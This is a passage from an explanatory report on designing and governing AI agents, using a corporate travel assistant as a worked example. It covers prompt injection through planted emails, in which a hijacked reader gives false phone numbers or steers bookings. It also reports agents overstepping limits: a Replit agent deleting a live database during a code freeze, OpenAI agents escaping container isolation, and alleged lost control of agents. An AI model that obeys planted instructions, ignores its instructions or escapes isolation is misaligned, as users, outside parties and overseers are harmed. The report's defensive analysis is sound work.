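Three of the six edits add travel to the user's own calendar. The other three each move a meeting with a colleague and come with a message to that colleague. The harness should show each move and its message as one request, then carry out both or neither. If it moved the meeting first and the user refused the message, the colleague might not learn about the new time. STPA is designed to find wrong-order failures like this one.

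Doshi and colleagues would let the first notification after a change go out without confirmation. With fixed templates, that would probably be safe for messages to the user's colleagues, and it would leave at most one prompt a day. But IMDA recommends approval for irreversible actions, and it counts sending communications as one of them. The team could keep the approvals for the first few months, then remove them for these messages if users rarely find a reason to refuse.

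### The decision record

A decision record is a short document in which a team explains an important design choice, so that people who later want to change the system know why it works as it does. The travel assistant's record could look like this:

| Choice | Clause | Alternative rejected | Test | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code sets the order of steps | Joint guidance, Oversight mechanisms; IMDA 2.1.2 | One agent that plans freely | Request a payment before the dates are confirmed; the harness refuses | Unusual trips need a person |
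| The assistant has its own identity and a grant from each user | Joint guidance, Identity management; IMDA 2.1.2; ASI03 | A shared service account | Request another employee's calendar; the service refuses | Theft of stored grants |
| The reader can't write, and the actuator takes only typed fields | Joint guidance, Manage third-party components; IMDA 2.3.1; ASI01 | One model with six tools and a filter | Plant instructions in 100 emails; no free text reaches the actuator | False but valid dates |
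| Messages use templates | IMDA 2.3.1; ASI02 | Free-text email | Move a meeting because of a private appointment; the message doesn't mention it | A message at the wrong time |
| The user approves messages and bookings over $200 | Joint guidance, Human in the loop; IMDA 2.2.2; ASI09 | Approval of all 40 calls | Insert a request that the user should refuse | Careless approval |
| At most two bookings a day go unapproved | Joint guidance, Resilience; IMDA 2.1.2; ASI10 | The card limit alone | Try three $200 bookings at once; the third waits | $400 a day until someone notices |

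The record should also state where the team departs from a framework. Even with the reader and actuator separated, the assistant goes beyond the six agencies' limit of low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A named manager could accept the risk for 20 employees for three months, after which the permission would expire unless the manager renewed it.

The team should review the record whenever something it depends on changes. IMDA's possible triggers include a new model, a modified tool, a drop in performance and a change in legal requirements. For this assistant, a new message template is also a good reason for a review, because a template with a free-text field would undo much of the protection.

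### What the design still doesn't stop

A false date in an email can still pass as a valid field, and the user may approve the ticket. The second run could check the dates against the conference website, but this doesn't help if the website is outdated or belongs to the attacker.

A hijacked reader can also choose badly among real offers. It might always pick the same airline, or pick a $190 flight when there is one for $120. Each booking would be within the limits, so the team would have to look for a pattern across many trips.

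The typed fields protect the actuator, but they don't protect people who read the model's text. If the user asks the assistant to summarise an email, a hijacked reader could include a false telephone number for the airline and tell the user to call it. Sotiropoulos gives an example in which false information in an assistant's memory influences the policy checks on a supplier payment. The assistant tells a finance employee that the payment has passed the checks, and the employee approves a fraudulent payment.

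The design also depends heavily on the code in the harness and actuator. If the actuator takes the price from the wrong field, a $2,000 ticket could look like a $200 one and go through without approval. This code is much smaller and easier to test than a language model, but a single error in it can disable several of the safeguards at once. A separate limit at the card issuer would still apply.

STPA can't make up for a loss that the team didn't list. Suppose the assistant always chooses the cheapest flight and regularly leaves an employee who uses a wheelchair only 35 minutes to change planes. The employee requested the trip, the price is within the limit and the calendar is correct. All the tests in the decision record would pass, because the team never asked employees with disabilities what they could lose.

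## Gaps when an agent acts on other organisations' services

The limits in the worked example hold because one company runs the harness, issues the tokens, keeps the logs and has a contract with the booking service. Suppose the assistant finds a small hotel in Lisbon that isn't on that service and tries to book a room on the hotel's own website. The hotel has no contract with the company, can't check its tokens and doesn't know the employee.

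Most frameworks address one organisation securing its own system, because that is what their readers can control. A company can log its own agent's tool calls, but it can't make another organisation, such as a hotel, keep matching records. Turner reports the OpenID Foundation's warning that current security frameworks are not equipped for the identity and authorisation problems that agents create.

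### Proving that an agent acts for a real user

The hotel wants to know whose software is visiting, whether a real person sent it and what that person allowed it to do. It can't verify any of this from an ordinary web request. A program can put any name in its user-agent string, the line of text in which a browser identifies itself.

Signed web requests can establish whose software is making a request. The agent's operator publishes a public key at its own web address and signs each request with the matching private key. The hotel's site fetches the public key and checks the signature, which shows that the request came from that operator and that nobody altered the signed parts. The signature format is already an Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) standard, and an IETF working group began adapting it to bots and agents in 2025 under the name Web Bot Auth. The signature identifies only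 the operator, so the hotel still can't tell whether the employee wanted the room or a planted email prompted the booking.

OAuth can prove the employee's consent if the hotel runs an authorisation server and the employee has an account there. But the hotel usually has to register the agent's software first, which is impractical for a site the agent has just found. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Campbell, 2026), a draft with co-authors from Anthropic and OpenAI, proposes a way to avoid setting up each agent separately. The hotel would decide once to trust the platform that hosts the agents. The platform would sign a statement naming one agent, and the hotel's server would exchange it for an access token, even if the agent was new to the server. The hotel's policy would determine what the token permits.

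The draft covers only agents acting on their own behalf and leaves access on behalf of a user, which the travel assistant needs, to other mechanisms. The draft also has no formal standing at the IETF. *Agents are going rogue* (McConvey, 2026) describes the same gap between an agent's identity and its authority. The FIDO standards group and GLEIF, which oversees identification codes for companies, are working on it.

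Better proof can also reduce the user's privacy. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, asks why anyone wants to identify agents and how identification affects the people the agents act for. If the assistant showed every hotel and airline the same identifier for an employee, those companies could combine their records and follow that person's searches. Using a different identifier for each site would prevent this, and a hotel doesn't need an identifier until someone books.

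### Passing authority along and taking it back

Suppose the hotel has its own booking agent, which orders an airport transfer from a taxi company's agent. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google released in April 2025 and gave to the Linux Foundation that June, can carry the messages between them. Each agent publishes an "agent card", a file listing its address, skills and accepted login methods. The travel assistant reads the hotel agent's card, logs in with one of those methods and sends a task. The hotel's agent returns a result or asks for more information. Neither company has to reveal its model, tools or instructions.

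A2A leaves each company to decide what a caller may do. When the hotel's agent contacts the taxi company, it normally logs in as the hotel, so the taxi company has to trust the hotel's claim that an employee wants the transfer and has set a limit of 40 euros. The authorisation server can narrow a token before passing it on inside one company, but this works across companies only if each server trusts the one before it.

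Withdrawing authority also takes longer. Suppose each company issues one-hour tokens and doesn't check whether the earlier grant still stands. The employee cancels the trip just after the hotel's agent receives its token. Almost an hour later, that agent can still exchange the token for one from the taxi company, which lasts another hour. The taxi transfer could therefore go ahead nearly two hours after the cancellation, and every further company could add an hour. If no server issued a token that expired later than the one it received, the delay would stay within one hour however long the chain. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework lets one company notify another that access has changed, but the two have to set up the connection first.

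The OpenID Foundation's white paper *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) includes trust between domains and repeated delegation among its use cases for agent authorisation. The community group behind the paper can't write a standard for these itself, because the foundation designed such groups not to produce specifications, as its *Let's Discuss Identity Management in AI* explains.

In June, the OpenID Foundation (2026) announced that its AuthZEN working group had approved two draft specifications. One covers requests that a policy can't authorise until something else happens, such as an approval, and the other covers authorisation for MCP tools. The first would suit a hotel booking that has to wait for a manager's approval, if the hotel's system supports it.

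Many other proposals overlap with this work. In *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?*, Flanagan (2026) found two independently developed proposals named AAuth. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) is developing an open standard called ODIS because it considers identity and delegation across organisations too large a problem for any one organisation to solve. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* (2026) announced a new name for a framework donated to the foundation.

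| Work | Purpose | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAuth, by Hardt | Authorisation for agents | Proposal; now an input to OpenID Foundation work |
| AAuth, by Rosenberg and White | An extension of OAuth | Proposal |
| AIMS | Identity management for agents | In development in an IETF working group |
| AuthZEN profiles | Pending approvals; MCP tools | Working group drafts |
| ODIS | Cryptographic identity across companies | In development |
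| KYA-OS | Open framework for agent identity | Published under that name since April |
| Workload Authorization Grant | Tokens for agents on a trusted platform | Individual draft |

Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, finds that the W3C and IETF directly duplicate each other's work less than one might expect, since many groups work on different parts of the problem. A company may therefore need several unfinished parts before an agent can make one booking. The IETF's OAuth group is re-examining long-standing assumptions because agents act with less direct human involvement. Flanagan (2026), in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, cautions that a proposal the group discusses is not yet an accepted standard.

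### Joining logs held by different owners

If the employee arrives in Lisbon and the hotel has no room, an investigator needs three logs: the company's, which shows the order it sent; the hotel's, which shows what it received; and the taxi company's, which shows a ride to an address. The investigator also needs a way to tell that all three belong to the same trip.

A web standard called Trace Context already lets services pass a shared reference number along with each request. Engineers use it to find faults in systems with many parts. The number is poor evidence in a dispute because any company in the chain can drop or change it. The standard also doesn't give the travel company a right to see the hotel's entries or require the hotel to keep them. If the travel company keeps its records for 90 days and the hotel deletes its own after 30, nobody can compare the two after day 30.

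The IETF's work on this is at a very early stage. Flanagan mentions a "Birds of a Feather" session on tracing delegation and interactions at the IETF 127 meeting in San Francisco. The IETF holds such sessions to find out whether a problem is clear enough, and enough people care about it, to justify a working group.

A common log format would not settle how much the companies should share. The travel company's log may include private email, which the hotel has no reason to see. For most disputes, the companies could exchange just the reference number, the times and the exact order, and keep the rest for a court or an agreed investigator.

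### Paying on someone else's site

In an ordinary card payment, the hotel learns that the card works and the bank learns that the hotel wants 180 euros, but neither learns what the employee asked the assistant to buy. If the employee disputes the charge, only the company whose agent may have made the mistake has a record of the request.

Google published its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to provide shared evidence in the form of signed records called mandates. In the original design, an employee who won't be present for the purchase signs an intent mandate, such as one for a room in Lisbon on 12 May at no more than 200 euros. The hotel signs a cart with the exact room and price. If the employee is present, they sign that cart as well. A separate payment mandate shows the card network and the bank that an agent was involved. In a dispute, the parties can compare what the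 employee signed with what the hotel sold.

In the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and the payment company Stripe released the same month, the agent gives the seller a payment token that works only for that seller and up to a set amount. A thief who copied the token could do little with it. Visa and Mastercard have their own schemes for agent payments.

These schemes help only if the agent, the seller and the payment company all support the same one, and a small hotel may support none. A signature also can't resolve every complaint. If the employee asked for a quiet room, the mandate can record those words, but software can't tell from the cart whether the room faces a nightclub.

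### When the user agrees but the service objects

The hotel might not want agents on its site, even if an agent has perfect proof of the employee's permission. *Amazon v. Perplexity* is the leading US case on this question. Amazon sued in November 2025 over Comet, Perplexity's web browser, whose AI assistant can shop for the user. Amazon had told Perplexity before the launch that its AI products were not allowed in the Amazon Store. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) reports that Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant.

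Amazon's objections were partly commercial. EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites* lists a worse shopping experience, privacy vulnerabilities, and AI traffic that Amazon has to filter out before charging advertisers. A district court barred Comet's assistant from Amazon in March 2026, but the Ninth Circuit appeals court paused the order within days, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

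On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit lifted the ban. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), it was the first federal appeals court to consider how the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, applies to agents. The law punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and the court read "whoever" to mean a person. Comet's assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives navigation instructions, but only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. The court therefore concluded that the user accesses Amazon, with the assistant as a tool. It also worried that a broader reading could make users criminally liable for using an AI-assisted browser.

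On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case (Yona, 2026). It argued that the ruling had weakened website owners' ability to set terms for "potentially destructive AI agents" (MediaPost, *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*). On 10 September, the court refused and left the August ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The case has returned to the district court. So far, the judges have decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on its hacking claims.

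The ruling may not protect the travel assistant. Its harness runs on the company's servers and would contact the hotel directly, and Ropes & Gray warn that such a design could lead to a different result. The legal advice therefore conflicts with the security advice, which favours a monitored gateway and direct connections over clicking through web pages. Moving the agent into the employee's browser might lower the legal risk but raise the security risk. An agreement with the hotel would avoid this trade-off.

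Website owners can also enforce their terms of service through contract law, which the court expressly left intact. In an earlier case, the data company hiQ won a ruling from the same court that collecting public LinkedIn profiles was not hacking, but a lower court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

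Before the decision, the Knight First Amendment Institute and the ACLU, a civil liberties organisation, urged the court to reject Amazon's broader reading of the law, as the institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents* notes. MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026) reports that a software industry association supported Amazon's request for a rehearing, arguing that the decision creates "profound uncertainty" about when an agent's operator is answerable for its actions. That concern is reasonable, because treating the user as the one who acts makes sense when the agent follows the user's request, but it is much less clear who is responsible when the agent does something the user never wanted.

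### Does a mistaken purchase bind the user?

The US federal E-SIGN Act allows an electronic agent to form a contract if its action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. The Act doesn't define when a language model's mistake, such as booking the Lisbon hotel for the wrong week, meets that condition. The Ninth Circuit described Comet's assistant as a tool, which may encourage sellers to hold users to mistaken purchases, but the court was interpreting a hacking law, not contract law.

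The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, lets people undo certain errors they make when dealing with another party's automated system, if that system gave them no chance to correct the error. This rule was written for mistakes like a person typing the wrong quantity, and it fits poorly when the buyer's own software made the error.

In 2024 the United Nations trade law commission adopted a model law with an optional rule for this situation. The seller can't rely on an automated action if the buyer could not reasonably have expected it and the seller knew or should have known that. A hotel that received an order for 40 rooms for one guest would probably have to check with the buyer, but a booking for the wrong week looks normal, so the hotel would have little reason to check. The rule has legal force only where a legislature adopts it.

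Other protections also have gaps for users of a travel assistant. EU consumers can usually withdraw from an online purchase within 14 days, but not from a flight or a hotel booking for specific dates. Employees on business trips do not have this right because they are not acting as consumers. US law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card use to $50, but a user who gave the agent the card may find it hard to argue that its use was unauthorised.

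### Who pays for other harm

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to show a defect, damage and a causal link, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or causal link that the injured person has shown to be likely. The maker of a defective component can also be liable, which could include the model's developer.

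The directive covers only certain kinds of damage, and many of the losses an agent is likely to cause fall outside it.

| What the assistant does | Does the directive cover the loss? |
|---|---|
| A defect leads to a traveller's injury | Yes |
| It destroys a user's private photos | Yes |
| It destroys the employer's business files | No, because it excludes data used for professional purposes |
| It pays 480 euros to the wrong hotel | No, because the loss is purely financial |
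| It reveals a medical appointment | Not for the breach of privacy alone; data protection law may provide compensation |

If the agent booked the wrong hotel, the employee or the company would have to rely on contracts and national law. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability. It would have made fault easier to prove, but would not have specified who pays when one company's agent misreads another company's website.

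Regulators have mostly applied existing duties to agents. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, said in January 2026 that organisations remain responsible for the data protection compliance of the agents they develop or deploy. In March, the Competition and Markets Authority told businesses something similar about consumer law. A company therefore can't blame its agent for a misleading offer or a leaked passport number. These statements are less helpful when two companies' agents contributed to the harm and each company blames the other.

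US guidance has not settled how to divide responsibility either. NIST's bulletin *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists clarifying the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users as future work.

### People who never used the agent

An agent can also harm people who have no relationship with its operator. The October 2026 US practices on agent incidents include steps for organisations to coordinate with affected parties and create a channel for outsiders to report incidents. NIST, NSA and CISA note that a control incident can involve unauthorised payments or messages to outside parties as well as break-ins.

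The reporting channel matters because the victim may notice a break-in first. Hugging Face disclosed July's break-in three days before OpenAI detected the activity that led to its full investigation, so a duty to notify victims would not have helped during those days. A contact address staffed around the clock might have connected the two investigations sooner.

Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, criticises the practices for leaving victims dangerously exposed. The criticism has some merit because the practices are voluntary, so a small company whose server an agent has damaged can't use them to demand notice, logs or compensation. But the three agencies could not have created such rights in a guidance document. That would take a new law, unless an existing one already applies.

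California is testing whether existing law is enough by suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. Attorney General Rob Bonta filed the suit on 16 November, alleging unfair business practices and a public nuisance. The state claims the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested dangerous models in an exploitable environment without proper oversight (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026). It also alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents but publicly disclosed only 27 (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026).

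According to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026), OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. The challenge may be industry-wide, but the reply doesn't address whether OpenAI's own precautions were adequate. No court has ruled on the allegations yet.

The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) argues that the public should not have to bear the cost of protecting itself from unsafe experiments. The remedies the state seeks may do little to shift that cost. It wants court orders to stop the alleged practices, restitution, the surrender of profits, and penalties of $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both defendants, the penalties would total $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500). A court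 could count violations differently, and the orders would probably affect OpenAI more than the penalties would. Restitution covers money or property a defendant improperly obtained, so it might not pay for a victim's repairs.

### What a designer can do now

A team can narrow every one of these gaps but can't close any of them alone.

| Gap | What the team can do now | What has to come from others |
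|---|---|---|
| Proof of the user | Sign requests, identify the agent honestly, and use the service's own account linking | A standard for showing a user's consent to an unfamiliar site |
| Chains of agents | Bar outside agents from delegating further, or set an expiry and a spending limit for each step | A standard for narrowing and revoking authority across companies |
| Separate logs | Put a reference number in every order, save confirmations and agree on retention periods | A standard format, and a legal right to relevant records |
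| Payment | Use a virtual card that works for one seller and one amount | A payment protocol that sellers and banks widely support |
| Services that object | Check the terms and stop when a site blocks the agent | Court rulings on agents that run on a company's servers |
| Mistaken purchases | Prefer refundable bookings, and state in the user's contract who pays for the agent's errors | A court or legislature to decide when an error binds the user |
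| Other harm | Agree on liability with suppliers and buy insurance | A legislature, for financial losses that current law leaves out |
| Third parties | Publish a monitored contact address and decide in advance whom to notify | A legal duty to notify and compensate victims |

A contract with each service covers several rows at once, because it can settle access, logs, cancellation and liability. The travel company can negotiate one with a large booking service, but it can't realistically negotiate one with every hotel in Lisbon. For the small hotel, the assistant can send the employee a link, the dates and the price, and let the employee book the room. This takes the employee a few minutes, but it avoids most of the questions about the agent's authority, because a person sees the hotel's terms, checks the dates and makes the purchase.

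## Whether following the frameworks makes agents safer

Building the travel assistant as the frameworks recommend takes extra engineering and means giving up some useful features, such as free-text email. The benefit depends on whether companies follow the frameworks, whether the frameworks cover the failures that occur, and whether agents built to them fail less often. Researchers have some evidence on the first two points and almost none on the last.

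### What developers and companies disclose

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 prominent general-purpose agents as they stood on 31 December 2025. The researchers recorded 45 facts about each agent, using public information and correspondence with developers, but did not test the agents. Eight of the facts concern safety, which makes 240 entries across the 30 agents. The researchers found no public information for 135 of these entries (56%).

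| What the developer discloses | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| A general AI safety framework | 15 |
| A sandbox or virtual machine | 9 |
| Results of internal safety tests | 5 |
| A safety report on the agent, not only its model | 4 |
| Safety testing by a third party | 3 |

A company may test its agent and publish nothing, so a missing entry doesn't prove that the agent lacks a safeguard. The developers had four weeks to correct their entries, but only four of them gave substantive comments.

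The safety frameworks in the table are mostly developers' own policies, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The index also predates the Singapore framework and the joint guidance, and OWASP's Top 10 had been out for only three weeks at the cut-off. The index therefore can't show how many developers follow the guidance on agents, but it is a baseline for later comparisons.

Certificates are more common than safety results. All but five of the agents had documented compliance with some standard, but many of these standards cover general information security. HubSpot, for example, lists certifications and a penetration test for its Breeze agents, but Staufer and colleagues found neither the test's method nor its results.

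Large companies that use AI are similarly vague. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which was funded by the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, examined public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies. Of the top 100, 71 reported some measure to reduce AI risks, but they rarely linked a measure to a particular risk. At least three reported a measure without acknowledging any AI risk, since 32 of the 100 acknowledged none.

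Surveys of managers suggest that companies are adopting agents faster than they are developing governance for them. *Context Engineering* (2026) cites a survey by the consultancy Deloitte of 3,235 senior leaders in 24 countries, in which 21% of companies had a mature governance model for agents and about 75% planned to deploy agents within two years. A McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies in mid-2025 found that 62% were at least experimenting with agents. Both firms sell advice on AI, and the respondents were describing their own companies. These figures don't show which frameworks the companies use.

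### Do the frameworks cover real failures?

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) compiles 487 public records of agent failures, attacks and demonstrated weaknesses. The researchers matched all 451 records within the scope of OWASP's Top 10 to at least one of its ten risks. This is encouraging, but the categories are broad enough that 350 records fit more than one. For 175 records, the match rests only on rules the researchers wrote. Their employer sells security products for agents.

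Listing a risk in a framework doesn't prevent it. In July 2025, a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database during a code freeze, despite repeated instructions not to change anything. The incident fits OWASP's Tool Misuse category, but a team could have read that entry and still given its agent write access to the database. Kumar and colleagues don't use the registry to judge whether controls work, because for 390 of its 487 records there is no information in the sources on how any safeguard performed.

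The registry is more useful for finding gaps in tests. It has 81 records of real harm involving generative systems in which the agent itself acted, and 34 of those had no attacker. InjecAgent, a well-known set of 1,054 security tests, contains only attacks. A company's agent could therefore do well on such tests and still delete the wrong files.

*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) scored 16 frameworks against a list of 193 threats. OWASP's agent security project came first with 65.3%, while NIST's AI RMF scored 48.7%. These percentages are better for ranking the frameworks than for estimating the share of threats covered, because the paper also reports that no framework covers most of any single category. A generative model drafted the threats, and the researchers did the scoring themselves. Still, guidance written for agents plausibly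 covers more of their problems than a general framework does.

A framework can also list every relevant risk without covering how those risks combine. In *The CASE Framework*, Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026) coded 62 documented failures by whether they involved a single agent, a group of agents, human oversight or day-to-day operations. Of these failures, 82% involved more than one of the four layers. They are promoting a framework built around the same layers, which may have influenced the coding. But the procurement agent's failure fits the pattern, since excessive access, weak identity checks and misleading logs all contributed to it.

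Some frameworks also lack the detail engineers need. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026) compares the 2026 incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google with NIST's general frameworks. It concludes that the categories are useful but need more detail on matters such as tool authorisation and communication between agents.

All these studies rely on reported incidents. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) compared two major incident databases and found 20 incidents with "agent" in the title in one database and 16 in the other, with only six appearing in both. A framework that covers every incident in one database may therefore miss some in the other, as well as failures that nobody has made public.

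### Do agents that follow a framework fail less?

No published study appears to have compared how often real agents fail with and without a framework. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that evidence on how well AI risk management works in practice is limited.

The nearest direct comparison is a simulation in *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare* (Prakash, Lind and Sisodia, 2026). It modelled invented healthcare organisations under four conditions: no governance, a simple registry of agents, a light version of NIST's AI RMF, and the paper's own framework. The paper's framework reduced simulated incidents by 56–63% compared with no governance. However, every event probability and detection rate was assumed, so the result reflects those assumptions and is not evidence about real hospitals.

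Real incident data can also mislead when the groups being compared contain different kinds of records. In the registry, 54% of the records about fully autonomous agents involved real harm, compared with 8% for agents that needed approval. This gap is weak evidence for human approval, because 23 of the 25 records in the approval group were vulnerability reports or research demonstrations, which rarely harm anyone whatever the agent's autonomy. When Kumar and colleagues adjusted the full registry for how each case became public, the figures were 45% for fully autonomous agents and 41% for those that needed approval, and this comparison still relies on very few approval cases.

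*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) examined 480 incidents involving all kinds of AI. Companies detected 24 of the incidents through their own monitoring. Of these, 87.5% showed at least partial compliance with the AI Act's duty to monitor systems after release, compared with 5.3% of the rest. The comparison is partly circular because the researchers counted how an incident came to light as evidence of monitoring. They also relied on keywords in public reports, and the duty does not yet apply to high-risk systems. The main limitation is that the sample contains only failures, so it can't show whether monitoring prevents them.

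Calculating a failure rate requires a count of agents or tasks as well as incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) identifies the lack of standard monitoring and reporting requirements as a significant gap. Until companies record both numbers in the same way, nobody can tell whether an organisation with ten reported incidents is careless or just more open than its competitors.

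### Evidence from ordinary security

The case for following the frameworks anyway rests partly on evidence from older systems. In *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, Gandal, Moore and colleagues used a mandatory government survey of Israeli firms to study six basic precautions: strong passwords, prompt updates, two-factor authentication, malware detection, supported software and encryption.

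In the raw data, firms with more precautions reported more incidents, probably because attractive targets protect themselves more and many firms buy protection only after an attack. To separate cause from effect, Gandal and colleagues used answers from 993 firms that knew of a 2017 government directive on cyber defence. They treated full implementation of the directive as a sign that a firm had taken precautions early. For the riskiest firms, they estimated that taking all six precautions cut the one-year probability of an incident from 80% to 42%.

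The estimate is uncertain, with a p-value of 0.09, above the usual 0.05 threshold. It also depends on the assumption that firms following the directive had fewer incidents only because of their precautions, but vigilant firms may differ in other ways. Even so, it is better evidence than anyone has for agents. The same precautions would help protect the travel assistant's servers and accounts, but they wouldn't stop a stranger's email from influencing which hotel it books.

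Evidence for certification is weaker. Gandal and colleagues cite a study of Norwegian electricity grid operators which found that ISO/IEC 27001, the information security counterpart of ISO/IEC 42001, had mixed effects on technical security.

Tests on agents support some of the frameworks' recommendations. Separating the model that plans from the model that reads outside content stopped nearly all the attacks in several benchmarks. Requiring human approval was much less reliable, because people often approved unsafe requests. A team using a framework that recommends both measures therefore has good reason to separate the models, even if nobody has tested the framework as a whole.

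Shared terms also make safeguards easier to check. An auditor can ask the travel company which control addresses OWASP's ASI06, memory poisoning, then plant a false note to test it. Without a common list, each company can describe its safeguards in its own way, and outsiders can't compare them. Saeri and colleagues point to climate reporting as a precedent. After the UK made listed companies publish their emissions every year, their emissions fell by roughly 8% compared with those of similar European companies. Emissions are easier to measure than an agent's safety, so reporting may not have the same effect on agents.

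### Compliance on paper and ageing advice

Critics worry that a company can satisfy a framework without changing its agent. Saeri and colleagues cite research on environmental reporting in which companies disclosed information strategically instead of changing what they did. Staufer and colleagues see a weak form of "safety-washing" in the agent market, where companies publish high-level safety policies but only selective evidence to support them. Nine of the 30 agents had published capability scores, but often without accompanying safety results.

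The travel company could do the same by listing "human approval" as a control while its employees approve every request without reading it. This is mainly a reason to test the agent instead of reading its documents. But a small team that spends a month writing policies also has a month less to build permission checks.

Many of the newer frameworks are also untested. *AgentStripes* (2026), a review of ways to assess agents, notes that one governance framework, AGENTSAFE, has only a plan for its validation. Experts have reviewed another model, which covers organisations' control over their agents, but no organisation has applied it yet.

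Saeri and colleagues cite an estimate that the length of tasks agents can complete on their own has doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, it has grown about a hundredfold since NIST published the AI RMF in January 2023. Limits on access stay useful as agents improve, but advice that depends on what agents can't do is more likely to become outdated. OpenAI's agents had got around the isolation between their containers months before the US practices for such incidents came out.

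### A trial that could settle the question

The most convincing study would randomly assign companies to follow a particular framework now or a year later. Random assignment would avoid the problem in the Israeli data, because a company's history of attacks would not affect which group it joined. Both groups would build agents for similar work with the same model and number of engineering hours. Otherwise, any difference in safety might be due to extra effort rather than the framework.

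Independent engineers would then check which controls each harness has, for example by testing whether it refuses an unapproved payment. If the companies in the framework group had complete documents but few working controls, a poor result would suggest that they had documented the framework's controls without implementing most of them. If the controls worked and the agents still failed just as often, the problem would be the framework's advice.

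The trial also needs identical monitoring in both groups. A company that follows the joint guidance keeps better logs, so it may find more incidents even if its agent causes fewer. The researchers could avoid this by recording outgoing actions at a gateway they control. They would count unauthorised payments, data leaks and destructive changes per 10,000 tasks. They would also count completed tasks, because an agent that refuses every request would cause no incidents but do no useful work.

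The size of the trial depends on how common serious incidents are. The figures below are for a trial with an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level if the framework halves the share of agents with at least one such incident.

| Agents with a serious incident, without and with the framework | Agents needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 40% and 20% | About 80 |
| 10% and 5% | About 430 |
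| 2% and 1% | About 2,300 |

A first stage could use test accounts, planted emails and ambiguous requests to make failures common enough for a small trial. This stage would test whether the framework helps against known problems. Researchers would still need a field trial to find out how much that help matters in ordinary use, and they would probably need a large cloud provider or insurer to help recruit enough companies. They should repeat the first stage with each new generation of models, since earlier results may not hold.

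A government could start more cheaply by adding questions about agents to a mandatory business survey. In Israel, 81% of the companies that received the survey responded. The questions would have to cover when each company adopted its controls, how many tasks its agents performed and which incidents followed, because a single snapshot would again not distinguish companies that prevented attacks from companies that had just suffered one.
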